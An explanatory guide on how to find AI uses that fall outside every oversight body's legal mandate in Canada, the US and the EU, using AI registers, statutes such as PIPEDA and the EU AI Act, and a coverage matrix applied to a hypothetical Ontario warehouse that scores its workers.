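# AI uses that no oversight body covers: how to find the gaps and close them

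## What an oversight gap is and how three federations divide power over AI

No single authority oversees artificial intelligence (AI) in Canada, the United States or the European Union. Privacy commissioners, labour ministries, insurance departments, bank supervisors and human rights agencies each examine the part that falls within their legal powers, which come from different legislatures at different levels of government. Several of these bodies may examine the same AI system, but some AI uses fall outside the legal powers of every public body. Such a use is called a jurisdictional gap.

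A hypothetical warehouse worker in Ontario picks orders for a private retailer, whose software turns her scanner data and camera footage into a daily productivity score. She is invented, but the legal limits she meets are real. The software counts the minutes she spends clearing a jammed conveyor as idle time, and she loses a bonus and, a few months later, her job. The scenario is plausible, since *Schedule 2 of Bill 149, the Working for Workers Four Act, 2023* (2024), a submission by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario to the provincial legislature, lists AI inferences about productivity, stress, fatigue and attention that can feed into pay, promotion and dismissal.

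She writes to that commissioner first, but the office oversees public bodies and health information, and Ontario has no privacy law of its own for private businesses. A post on the office's blog, *Access and Privacy in Private Sector Businesses*, refers people with concerns about a shop or a bank to the federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). She then writes to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which takes workplace complaints only from employees in "federal works, undertakings, or businesses". These include banks and telecommunications companies but not a retailer's warehouse.

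Ontario's labour ministry can do a little more. Provincial law requires employers with 25 or more employees to write a policy on electronic monitoring. But the worker has no right to challenge the policy's contents or to complain that her employer broke it, as the commissioner told two ministers in *MP Coteau's Report on Employee Monitoring* (2023). The law also doesn't limit what an employer may do with the data. A newer Ontario rule, in force since January 2026, makes employers disclose AI screening in job advertisements, but that doesn't help her because she already had the job. The province's human rights tribunal hears claims of discrimination on grounds such as sex, race or disability, but her score was wrong because of a conveyor.

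She can still sue her former employer over the dismissal. A court would decide what the employer owes her, but it would not inspect the software or check her co-workers' scores. In the 2024 submission, the commissioner wrote that about 7.5 million provincially regulated workers in Ontario have "no statutory privacy protections at all". The Law Commission of Ontario has since opened a review of workplace surveillance, including algorithmic scoring. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Feedback wanted*, the Law Commission regards the province's existing measures as first steps that leave many issues untouched.

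### The terms

An *oversight body* is a public body with legal power to examine how others act, such as a regulator, privacy commissioner, review agency or inspector. Its *mandate* is the legal text, usually a statute, that gives it jurisdiction and powers. Its *jurisdiction* is the people, activities and places over which it may lawfully act. A body with "AI" in its name may have no jurisdiction. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, for instance, does research and testing and is not an enforcement regulator, according to the Canadian chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide.

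These terms apply to an *AI use*, meaning one system used by one kind of actor for one purpose on one group of people. The definition is this narrow because the same software can be inside a body's jurisdiction in one setting and outside every body's jurisdiction in another. If a Toronto bank ran the warehouse's scoring software on its tellers, the federal commissioner could investigate. If a Montreal warehouse ran it on pickers, Quebec's privacy regulator, which issued guidance on algorithmic management tools in 2025, could investigate. Even the Ontario retailer would come under the federal commissioner if it used the software to profile its shoppers. According to lawyers at the firm Gowling WLG, PIPEDA does not apply to a provincially regulated employer's own staff, but it does apply to personal information that the employer collects for commercial purposes.

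A *jurisdictional gap* is an AI use that no oversight body has legal power to examine. Proving that a gap exists is hard because it requires ruling out every body that might have power over the use.

*General law*, meaning law that applies to everyone whatever the technology, does not close a gap in this sense. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its website chatbot had given a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares. The customer got a remedy under general law, but he knew the advice was wrong and was willing to bring a case, whereas the warehouse worker's colleagues may not know they have a score.

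Three other problems look much like a gap to the person who suffers from them.

An *unenforced rule* covers a use that an oversight body may examine but in practice does not. Canadian Lawyer's *Using AI-powered recruitment platforms can compound your liability for discrimination* gives the example of David, a job applicant with multiple sclerosis who asked for a disability accommodation and received an automated rejection eleven minutes later. Human rights law prohibits employers from rejecting people for a disability, and Ontario's tribunal can hear such a claim, but David cannot prove that an algorithm screened him out. A new regulator with the same access to evidence would not help him much.

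A *weak rule* is one that a body applies but that demands little or carries small penalties. ProPublica investigated EviCore, a company that American insurers hire to decide whether to pay for treatments. EviCore's algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval. Requests above a cut-off pass automatically, and the rest go to the company's nurses and doctors for review, though only a doctor can issue a final refusal. Former employees said the company could raise the cut-off, for example from 75% to 95%, to send more requests to review and increase refusals. Cigna, which owns EviCore, answered that it uses algorithms only to speed up approvals. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told the reporters that raising or lowering the number of reviews did not appear to violate any standard, though he found some of the payment arrangements troubling. Connecticut's insurance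 department, which has jurisdiction over the company, examined 196 files, found more than 77 violations and fined EviCore $16,000, or about $200 a violation.

An oversight body can also have weak powers. *Workplace Privacy*, a guide from the Canadian technology law clinic CIPPIC, explains that the federal privacy commissioner can investigate an employer and report findings but cannot order the employer to do anything. The bank teller in Toronto can write to the commissioner, who may only be able to make recommendations.

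*Overlap*, the reverse of a gap, occurs when two or more bodies may examine the same use. A Canadian bank that uses AI to decide on loans must deal with the federal privacy commissioner over personal information, human rights law over discrimination and, from May 2027, a model risk guideline from the bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions. Businesses complain about overlap far more than about gaps. Naglie (2026), in *Canada's AI Coordination Gap*, warns that provinces, agencies and regulators are writing privacy and procurement rules separately, so small firms must build to several specifications for one market. That complaint and the Ontario commissioner's are both sound because they concern different uses. A firm selling software to three provincial governments may face three sets of rules, while a private employer in Ontario who buys the same software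 to score staff may face almost none.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. An unenforced rule needs staff, money or better access to evidence, a weak rule needs an amendment, and only a gap needs a new or wider mandate. *Finding the balance* (2026), from the Canadian law firm Osler, argues that governments should first apply the laws they have and legislate only where "genuine gaps" remain. That order is reasonable, but it assumes that someone has checked which gaps are genuine.

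### How the three divide power

**Canada.** The constitution gives the provinces power over property and civil rights, which covers contracts and most workplaces. Ottawa regulates fewer industries. These include aviation, banking, nuclear energy and shipping, along with local private businesses in the northern territories, according to the BCCLA, a civil liberties association in British Columbia. Parliament also has powers over criminal law and over trade and commerce that apply across industries. Federal competition law and the part of PIPEDA that protects customers are based on these powers.

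PIPEDA therefore covers customers across most of the country but employees only in federal industries. Quebec has had its own law covering private-sector workers since 1994, and Alberta and British Columbia have had theirs since 2004. Ontario has never passed one. The Ontario commissioner wrote in a 2023 letter that federal legislation cannot fill this gap because of the constitutional division of powers, which leaves the responsibility with the province.

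As of December 2026, Canada has no general AI statute. The government proposed one in 2022, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Bill C-36, the federal privacy bill of June 2026, has no equivalent, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026). Canada does have narrower rules, such as Ontario's disclosure duty for job advertisements, Quebec's rules on fully automated decisions about people, and a binding federal directive on automated decision-making inside federal departments.

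**United States.** Federal agencies have only the powers Congress gave them by statute. The states hold the rest, including the police power, a broad authority to legislate for health, safety and welfare. *The Police Power and Federalism* describes how far federal power has nonetheless expanded since the 1930s, and how much discretion the federal government keeps to replace state policy with its own. When federal law displaces state or provincial law, this is called *pre-emption*.

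In US health insurance, the regulator depends partly on who pays the claims. State insurance departments regulate the policies that insurers sell. But many large employers pay their workers' claims out of their own funds, and the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law of 1974, puts those plans under the US Department of Labor and exempts them from most state law. Two patients with the same illness, whose claims go through the same automated review, can therefore have different regulators, and a strict state law on automated denials may protect only one of them. Slides published by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) leave open whether ERISA pre-empts state reforms aimed at automated review.

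Overlap is just as common in Washington. The law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi studied how Congress gives several agencies fragmented and overlapping powers, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell. One reason they consider is that Congress may gain strategically.

The United States has no general federal AI statute either. Members of Congress have proposed a federal AI regulator, but no such bill is law. Federal policy rests on older statutes, executive orders and agencies with authority over particular sectors. Some states have their own AI laws. California, Colorado and Utah, for example, have passed laws requiring transparency and guardrails to prevent abuse of automated systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*.

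**European Union.** The EU divides power much as a federation does, though it is not a federal state. Member countries give it powers by treaty and keep the rest. The EU writes much of the law, and national authorities do most of the enforcing. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation applies throughout the EU, and each country's own data protection authority enforces it. The regulation covers employees, so a warehouse worker in Lyon or Rotterdam can complain to the national authority.

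The EU is the only one of the three with a general AI statute, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026. The Act sorts AI uses by risk, prohibits a few, and classes the use of AI to manage workers as high-risk. National authorities supervise most of these uses, while the European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models, the large systems on which many products run.

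This arrangement changes where a gap is likely to appear. In Ontario the rule itself is missing, whereas an EU rule may apply in all member countries but have no enforcer in one that has not yet named an authority or given it the necessary powers. This gap would not be apparent from the EU's legislation alone.

### Why gaps arise

Some gaps exist because legislators wrote laws around older categories. PIPEDA, the federal privacy law, is about 25 years old and covers commercial activities and federal industries. Ontario's employment standards law developed around matters such as wages and hours. Software that collects data about a worker to set her pay involves both privacy and employment, but PIPEDA does not apply to her employer, and the Ontario law has almost no rules on data.

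Some old laws still cover new technology because they are worded generally. In 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal ruled against Clearview AI, a foreign facial recognition company that had collected pictures of residents from public websites. The judges accepted that the province's privacy law could apply to the company even after it had stopped operating in Canada. That law refers in general terms to collecting personal information, which includes scraping pictures of faces. Mandates tend to fail where they name particular kinds of organisation or particular events, as with Ontario's "publicly advertised job posting", because even an ordinary AI use can then fall outside the list.

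Other gaps follow from limits that reserve a matter for another level of government. Parliament left employees of provincially regulated businesses out of PIPEDA because the provinces have jurisdiction over their workplaces, and Congress barred states from regulating self-insured health plans so that employers would face one national set of rules. Both limits have a reasonable purpose, but the people they affect are protected only if the other government acts. If it does not, the limit still applies and no body oversees the AI used on them.

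The American law professor William Buzbee gave a less obvious explanation in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), which adapts the old story of the common pasture. Herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding one more animal while all share the damage. Buzbee argued that when many governments or agencies could deal with a problem and none is clearly responsible for it, the opportunity to regulate is a shared resource that everyone uses too little. An official who ignores the problem is unlikely to be blamed. One who acts cannot control the other regulators, whose decisions may make the new rule ineffective, and will find it hard to claim credit for success. People who want a rule do not know which office to press, so doing nothing becomes the easiest course for everybody.

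Climate policy fits this theory poorly. No American state can slow global warming by itself, and its industries would bear the costs of trying, so the theory predicts that states will do nothing. Yet McAllister found in *Regional Climate Regulation* that by 2009 twenty-five of the fifty states had joined regional programmes to cut greenhouse gases, and twenty-one had set statewide targets. State leaders had gains that a simple count of costs leaves out, such as pleased voters, a national reputation and a good position in future emissions markets. Engel (2006), in *Harnessing the Benefits of Dynamic Federalism in Environmental Law*, argues that broad, overlapping authority may be essential to prompting regulation, since one level of government can act when the other does not.

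The objection is strong for problems that make headlines. McAllister doubted that it extends to less politically prominent issues, where leaders probably go back to weighing only economic costs and environmental benefits. AI raises both kinds of issue. Hiring algorithms and insurance denials attract legislators, and states and provinces have acted on them without waiting for others. The scoring of current employees gets less attention, so Buzbee's account seems the better guide to what officials will do about it.

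The theory does not explain everything even there. It is about problems that several bodies could take on, so it better explains why rules go unenforced, or why legislatures with shared power leave a subject alone, than why a gap that only one legislature can close stays open. Ontario's gap is one that only its own legislature can close. The commissioner publicly named the responsible government in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and three other provinces solved the same problem long ago, so confusion about whose job it is cannot be the main reason the gap remains.

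### Where gaps cluster

These causes operate everywhere, but they leave gaps most often in three places.

The most familiar gaps are private uses outside a law's reach, such as the Ontario warehouse. Others arise from a *threshold*, which is a level of size, revenue, computing or risk below which a law does not apply. For example, an Ontario firm with 24 employees does not need a monitoring policy or an AI notice in its job advertisements.

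Gaps also arise around a *contractor system*, an AI system that an outside company builds or runs for an organisation under oversight. The oversight body's mandate may name the hospital, ministry or insurer but not its supplier. Connecticut's department fined EviCore directly, but a body with power only over insurers would have had to work through the insurer's contract. Patients can also have trouble telling that a contractor is involved. One refusal letter that ProPublica examined disclosed in a single sentence of 8-point type that the insurer had handed the decision to EviCore.

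The remaining group is government uses of AI that legislators exempted from the ordinary rules or never assigned an outside examiner. Ontario passed a law on public-sector AI in November 2024, and the province's privacy commissioner criticized it for lacking explicit independent oversight (Singh, 2024, *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings*). Security agencies are even harder to oversee. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member country, and the AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so only a country's own law determines whether anyone may examine such a system.

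## Listing the AI uses and reading the mandates

The search for gaps begins with a list of AI uses, because nobody can check who oversees a use that is missing from the list. Websites and annual reports make the oversight bodies an easy place to start, but starting there tends to turn up only the uses they already watch.

### Describing a use

Each entry needs to name the system, the actor that uses it, the purpose, the people affected and the place. If one of these details is missing, there may be no single answer to who oversees the use. The entry "facial recognition", for example, identifies the system only roughly and omits the other four details.

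A hypothetical supermarket in Ontario uses cameras to compare shoppers' faces with pictures of people it has banned for theft. The same software compares employees' faces with staff photographs to record when they start and stop work. The federal privacy commissioner may investigate what happens to the shoppers, because PIPEDA protects customers. No privacy law protects the employees. Someone who listed this as "facial recognition, supermarket, Ontario" with only shoppers in mind would mark the entry as covered and miss the gap for employees.

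Government uses vary just as much. CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) describes two federal ones. The passport programme uses facial recognition to confirm identities and detect fraud, and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) has used face-matching to sort images and videos, only on evidence it obtained lawfully, according to the force. Usable entries for the supermarket and the two federal uses would look like this:

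| System | Actor | Purpose | People affected | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-matching against a list of banned people | Private supermarket | Spot suspected thieves | Shoppers | Ontario |
| Face-matching against staff photographs | The same supermarket | Record working hours | Employees | Ontario |
| Facial recognition on passport applications | Federal passport programme | Confirm identity, detect fraud | Applicants | Canada |
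| Face-matching in software that sorts images and video | RCMP investigators | Process evidence | Anyone who appears in it | Wherever the force investigates |

Legal definitions can help with wording the list. The EU's AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes marked, distinguishes *verification*, a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be, from *identification*, a comparison with a database of many people. It also distinguishes identification at a distance in real time from identification done later. A list that ignores these distinctions will be hard to match with the Act.

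The list also needs a rule for when to stop splitting entries, or it will grow without end. One workable rule is to split an entry when a change in one of the five details could change which body has power over that use, and otherwise to leave it whole. For example, two supermarket chains that screen shoppers in Ontario with different software can share a row, but a chain's screening of shoppers and its screening of staff need separate rows.

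### Government registers

Governments' lists of their own AI are the easiest place to begin. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, listing over 400 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and noted that the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Roughly four in five therefore have no entry, and readers cannot tell from the register whether those institutions use no AI or did not report it.

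Canada's federal AI register probably omits some systems because of how officials built it. The government describes it as an early version assembled from existing material, such as impact assessments, access to information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. Officials could easily have missed a system that nobody had assessed or asked about. Before the register existed, Joanna Redden of Western University had compiled a database showing hundreds of federal AI uses, according to Global News.

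*Canada's proposed AI Register*, by the law professor Teresa Scassa, describes the register's 23 data fields, including the responsible department, the developer, the system's status, its data sources and whether it uses personal information. None of the fields she describes records whom a system affects or where. The omission matters because internal systems can still affect the public, and Das and colleagues found that departments deploy 86% of the systems internally. One such tool highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers, so it affects the employers and workers as well as the officers who use it. Whoever makes the list has to add the affected people by hand.

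About 21% of the register's entries report using personal information, and 24% do not specify their data practices, so nobody can tell from the register alone whether privacy law applies to that 24%.

Scassa expects that the government may leave out some uses for reasons of cybersecurity, national security or law enforcement, but she thinks openness about predictive policing and facial recognition is clearly in the public interest. The Dutch national register does disclose both, among its 13 entries on policing. It also covers municipalities, while Canada's register covers only the federal government. Ontario's ministries report their AI uses to another ministry every year but do not have to publish the reports. A second version of the federal register is due by the end of 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

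American federal agencies have published inventories for longer, and theirs are much larger. The 2025 edition, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of these, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

The total is more certain than the growth rate. Officials say the number of uses rose 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69% and counts 41 agencies, and its percentages imply about 2,130 uses in 2024. FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, whether the increase came from better reporting or new uses. "It's probably both and also NASA," she said. NASA's uses rose by about 2,260%, to 425.

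The US inventory counts something closer to individual AI uses than Canada's does. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which AI serves an agency's work, so one product can appear several times. Agencies must include AI that sits inside other software and AI that a contractor built for them, and must lean towards inclusion when unsure. They may report 20 common uses once for the whole agency, such as summarising long reports or unlocking a phone with a face. The inventory excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research. Agencies may withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, but not to avoid embarrassment.

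Agencies do not always follow these instructions. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) found in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* that the Department of Housing and Urban Development published an inventory in 2022 declaring no AI uses, although an earlier report to a federal advisory body had identified some. Brookings notes that the 2025 inventory leaves out any AI that the Department of Government Efficiency deployed. More than 85% of the deployed uses that agencies classed as "high-impact" lacked some of the required risk information.

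The "high-impact" label is a poor way to choose which AI uses to map. In 2024 the label was "rights- or safety-impacting" and covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. A year later it covered only AI that was the principal basis for the outcome, and agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Those uses are still in the inventory, but agencies no longer have to report on their testing or on how people can appeal.

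The EU's database, unlike these two, is meant to cover private companies. The AI Act requires companies to register high-risk systems, such as those for schools, policing and managing workers, before putting them into use. As of December 2026 the database does not exist, and the European Commission will set it up only in the second half of 2027, according to Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*. He adds that lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the separate article on registration unchanged, so companies may already have been required to register since August 2026.

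The database will be incomplete even after it opens. It will not list systems outside the high-risk categories. Systems that companies sell before the high-risk rules start escape those rules, which gives companies a reason to sell early, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* explains that a provider that judges its own system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, though with less information, despite a proposal to remove that duty. The duty to register falls mainly on providers, so the database may show that a scoring tool is on sale in France without showing which warehouses use it.

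### Finding the private uses

Neither the Canadian nor the American register covers AI that private businesses use for their own purposes, such as the systems in the warehouse and the supermarket. These are the uses that oversight bodies are least likely to cover, and finding them requires less organized sources.

Procurement records (tenders and contracts) name a buyer and a supplier and often describe the system's purpose, sometimes before it is running. They directly cover only public bodies, since private firms rarely publish their purchases. They also miss systems an organisation builds itself, which make up 43% of Canada's register, and AI added through updates to software bought years ago. For the private sector, they are most useful as indirect evidence, because a supplier that sells a scoring tool to a ministry probably sells it to companies too and may name them in its marketing.

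Incident databases collect reports of harm and cover private companies, but they over-represent failures that are dramatic or that somebody noticed. Official reporting has the same bias. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one leading to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law. A warehouse score that wrongly costs a worker her bonus would count only if it broke one of those rights laws. Canada has not settled on an approach. From July to September 2026, the government asked the public how to track serious incidents through its consultation *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026).

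Complaints are the source closest to a real AI use, because a complainant can usually name the organisation, the place and what happened to her. But they depend on people knowing that AI was involved, and David, the rejected job applicant, could only suspect it. The complaints most useful for finding gaps are those a body turned away for lack of jurisdiction, which would include the warehouse worker's letters to two privacy commissioners. A commissioner who sorted these rejected complaints by subject would have the start of a list of gaps.

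Where records are missing, a list-maker can start from the decisions managers make in a given industry, such as hiring, scheduling, pay, discipline and dismissal. For each one, the list-maker can ask what software vendors sell and whether employers or unions have seen it in use. Ontario's new rule on job advertisements should provide direct evidence for hiring, at least among employers above its size threshold. It helps to mark each entry as confirmed or plausible. A plausible entry is still worth checking against the law, since a legislature can act before anyone is harmed, but it isn't proof that the practice exists.

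### Five questions for each mandate

The other half of the work is reading each oversight body's mandate. Most of what matters in a mandate is whom the body may examine, for what activity, above what size, where, and with what powers. The AI Act is a good one to practice on because Article 2 covers some of these points clearly and others not at all.

The article covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors, certain product manufacturers and representatives of foreign providers. People who use AI for purely personal activities have no duties as deployers.

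*What activity?* The Act covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. It leaves out systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", the military exclusion does not apply to a camera system that an army shares with the traffic police.

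The article sets no minimum size by number of employees or revenue, so a firm of five people is within scope. The Act's threshold is risk, because the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are defined in other articles and an annex. Laws often put thresholds outside the main scope clause like this, in definitions, schedules or regulations.

The EU AI Act applies to organisations in the EU and to those elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU. It therefore covers an American company that uses an AI system on a server in Ohio to score warehouse workers in Rotterdam.

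The Act's scope article, Article 2, sets out what the statute covers, but not whether a particular body in a particular country has the power to act on it. The Act defines a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, by reference to a separate 2019 regulation, and each country must then choose its own authority. For AI that the EU's institutions use themselves, the authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

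Each power needs its own entry because few mandates grant a body the power to demand documents, inspect premises, order changes and impose fines in every case. The powers to demand documents and inspect premises matter most in the search for gaps, since a body with neither sees only what a company chooses to show it.

Every answer also needs the date from which the rule applies. The AI Act's rules for systems that manage workers apply only from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Until December 2027, a worker in Rotterdam can rely on data protection law but not on the rules for worker management, so a map that marks her as covered by them would be wrong.

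Reading one statute is rarely enough to determine what an oversight body covers. Someone who reads only a state insurance code could miss that ERISA exempts self-insured plans from state insurance regulation. Court decisions can also change what a body covers.

### Asking the agencies themselves

It would be quicker if oversight bodies answered these questions about themselves, and the US government once told them to. A 2019 executive order directed agencies with regulatory powers to review their authority over AI. According to Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the instructions in November 2020, about 16 months late. The memorandum, M-21-06, told each agency to identify the statutes that let it regulate AI, the information it collected from the organisations it regulates, and any legal limits on collecting or sharing that information. Agencies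 also had to list regulatory actions they might take and barriers to AI that stakeholders had raised. OMB provided a template and required agencies to publish their answers by May 2021.

In late 2022, about a year and a half after the deadline, the researchers searched for answers from 41 agencies. They found five (12%), from the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs; the Environmental Protection Agency; and the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

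The five agencies' responses differed greatly. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. USAID identified no statutory authority and no planned regulation. Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency gave more detail. The Department of Health and Human Services named 11 statutes that directly or indirectly allowed it to regulate AI, more than 32 collections of information, 10 barriers and four planned actions. The agencies that published nothing included the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Transportation, which regulates civil aviation and vehicle safety.

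The 12% figure is somewhat uncertain. OMB had not said which agencies had to reply, and the researchers could not find out by asking, so they compiled the list of 41 from cabinet departments, independent regulators and USAID. Some of the 36 agencies for which they found no reply may not have had to reply, and the search covered only public documents. But it is hard to read the order in a way that exempts the regulator of aircraft and cars.

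Lawrence and colleagues blame thin staffing and expertise along with vague instructions, and recommend that future orders name the agencies concerned and say what a missing answer means. The response to a later request gives that some support. When OMB asked agencies for plans on managing their own use of AI, 55 published plans or written statements. Of the 24 major agencies covered by a federal financial management law, 19 met the deadline and the rest followed within weeks, according to *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a follow-up from Stanford's AI institute. That request was easier to answer, though, because agencies know their own software better than the limits of their legal powers.

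Even if every agency had fully complied with M-21-06, their answers would not have shown which AI uses no agency covered. OMB asked each agency what it could regulate. To find the gaps, someone would have had to compare all 41 answers with a list of AI uses, and the instructions that the Stanford researchers describe did not assign anyone that task. The memorandum's stated aim also leaned towards removing barriers to AI, so agencies had little reason to look for uses outside their authority.

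### Misreading a mandate

The M-21-06 answers show that what an agency publishes about AI can be a misleading guide to its authority. USAID published a plan but had no authority to list in it, while the Department of Transportation published nothing, even though its regulators have obvious authority over AI in aircraft and cars.

Accurate publicity can also mislead. The Ontario commissioner's advice to look to PIPEDA is sound for a shop's customers, but a list-maker who relied on it would wrongly mark the supermarket's time clock as covered. Strategies, speeches and guidance help the list-maker find the statute, but the map should include only the statute, its regulations and the court decisions on it.

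Unused powers are easy to misread. A general phrase in a statute may seem to cover an AI system, but until the oversight body has relied on that phrase, nobody knows whether a court would agree or whether the body itself reads it that way. Some of the 11 statutes that the Department of Health and Human Services listed authorise it only "indirectly", and a company's lawyers would contest that kind of power. By contrast, the power in British Columbia's privacy law has survived a challenge from Clearview AI.

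The opposite mistake is to assume that a body lacks a power because it has never used it. A body that has never opened a case about hiring software may have full power to do so. Marking each power on the map as tested, untested or disputed avoids both mistakes. The easiest way to check an untested power is to write to the body, describe one AI use in its five details and ask whether it would accept a complaint. The reply doesn't settle the law, but a written refusal is strong evidence of a gap, and a future complainant can hold the body to a yes.

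## Matching uses to mandates, with a worked example

A *coverage matrix* is a table that matches AI uses, in rows, to the mandates of oversight bodies, in columns. Each cell records what one body is allowed to do about one use. Ten uses and ten bodies make a hundred cells, and the list-maker has to check every one, even where the answer seems obvious.

A three-level score in each cell works better than a yes or no, which would hide the fact that many bodies can examine only one aspect of a use. A body gets 0 if it has no mandate over the use. It gets 1 if its mandate covers only one aspect, such as discrimination the system may cause or a notice the employer must hand out. It gets 2 if it has a mandate over the use itself and enough power to examine it, for instance by demanding documents.

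A row of zeros marks a gap. A row with 1s but no 2 needs study, because the bodies scored 1 may offer nothing to most of the people affected. A row with a 2 is not a gap, though the body concerned may be too weak or too busy to do much.

The score measures jurisdiction only, so a short note beside it should record limits such as "cannot issue orders" or "untested". A cell that nobody has checked should stay blank, because later readers could not tell whether a 0 was a finding or an unchecked cell.

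### A warehouse in Ontario

This example uses the hypothetical retailer whose software scored the Ontario warehouse worker. Suppose it has 60 employees in the province and no union, and managers use each picker's daily score to set bonuses and choose whom to dismiss. The software also uses camera footage to estimate how tired or attentive each picker is, the kind of inference that the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario has warned about.

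Six bodies might have power over these uses: the federal privacy commissioner, Ontario's privacy commissioner, the labour ministry's employment standards officers, its health and safety inspectors, the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario, and labour arbitrators, who settle disputes between employers and unions. Where a score depends on the size of the firm or the presence of a union, the cell gives both scores.

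| AI use | Federal privacy commissioner | Ontario privacy commissioner | Employment standards (60 / 20 employees) | Health and safety | Human rights tribunal | Labour arbitration (no union / union) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each picker's daily output | 0 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Setting bonuses by the score | 0 | 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Choosing whom to dismiss by the score | 0 | 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 / 2 |
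| Estimating tiredness or attention from footage | 0 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 / 2 |

Both privacy commissioners score 0 in every row, since neither has jurisdiction over a private retailer's staff. That includes the last row, on tiredness, even though Ontario's commissioner also oversees health information. Ontario's privacy statutes apply their definitions of personal information and personal health information mainly to public institutions and health-care providers, and a retailer is neither. Someone who checked only the kind of data would wrongly give Ontario's commissioner a 2 in that row. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Management at Work* (Molnar, 2025), a review that office commissioned, marks most of the staff-monitoring technologies it lists, from webcams to wearable sensors, as able to gather both kinds of information as Ontario law defines them.

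Employment standards is the only column that changes with the size of the firm, because the duty to write a monitoring policy starts at 25 employees, counted on January 1. According to the Government of Ontario's guide to the rule, the policy must describe how, in what circumstances and for what purposes the employer monitors staff. The guide's examples include a sensor that measures how quickly grocery cashiers scan items, so the pickers' scanners count too. The employer does not have to publish the scoring formula or how often it is wrong. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to the legal blog Canada Employment Human Rights Law (2026).

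The only complaint about the policy that officers may investigate is that the employer did not give workers a copy in time, usually within 30 days.

The officers score 1 for bonuses and dismissals at firms of either size. They can check whether an employer paid the wages it owed, which may include a bonus tied to output, and whether a dismissed worker received termination pay. The software's score might come up as evidence in such a case. An employer can use monitoring data to argue that a worker lost the right to termination pay through wilful misconduct. An officer could weigh that data when deciding on the pay, but could not order the firm to correct the software.

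Ontario employers must take every reasonable precaution to protect their workers. A health and safety inspector could therefore examine a working pace that injures people, along with any score or bonus that encourages it. The inspector has no reason to examine a score that is inaccurate but puts no one at risk. These 1s should be marked "untested" until an inspector has used the duty against scoring software.

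The human rights tribunal scores 1 in every row because it hears discrimination claims against employers of any size. The tiredness estimates could easily lead to such a claim, for example if the software marked down workers whose disability affects their posture or movement.

### Studying the rows without a 2

None of the four rows is all zeros, but Ontario may still have a gap here. Human rights law is so broad that almost any AI use affecting workers scores at least 1, so a search for all-zero rows would find very little. Rows without a 2 therefore need study.

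The study consists of asking, for each mandate, what must happen before the body can act and whether that normally happens when the system runs. The jammed conveyor that spoiled the worker's score involved neither injury nor discrimination, so the health and safety and human rights mandates do not help her. At the firm of 60 she can complain if nobody gave her a copy of the monitoring policy, but at the firm of 20 she cannot complain even about that.

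At both firms, a public body can examine whether the daily score is accurate only if someone can allege discrimination or danger. For most pickers, the first and last rows are therefore gaps at both firms, and the only difference between having 60 employees and having 20 is one document. The bonus and dismissal rows are only slightly better, because an officer can check that the worker received what the employer's formula entitled her to, but not whether the formula was fair.

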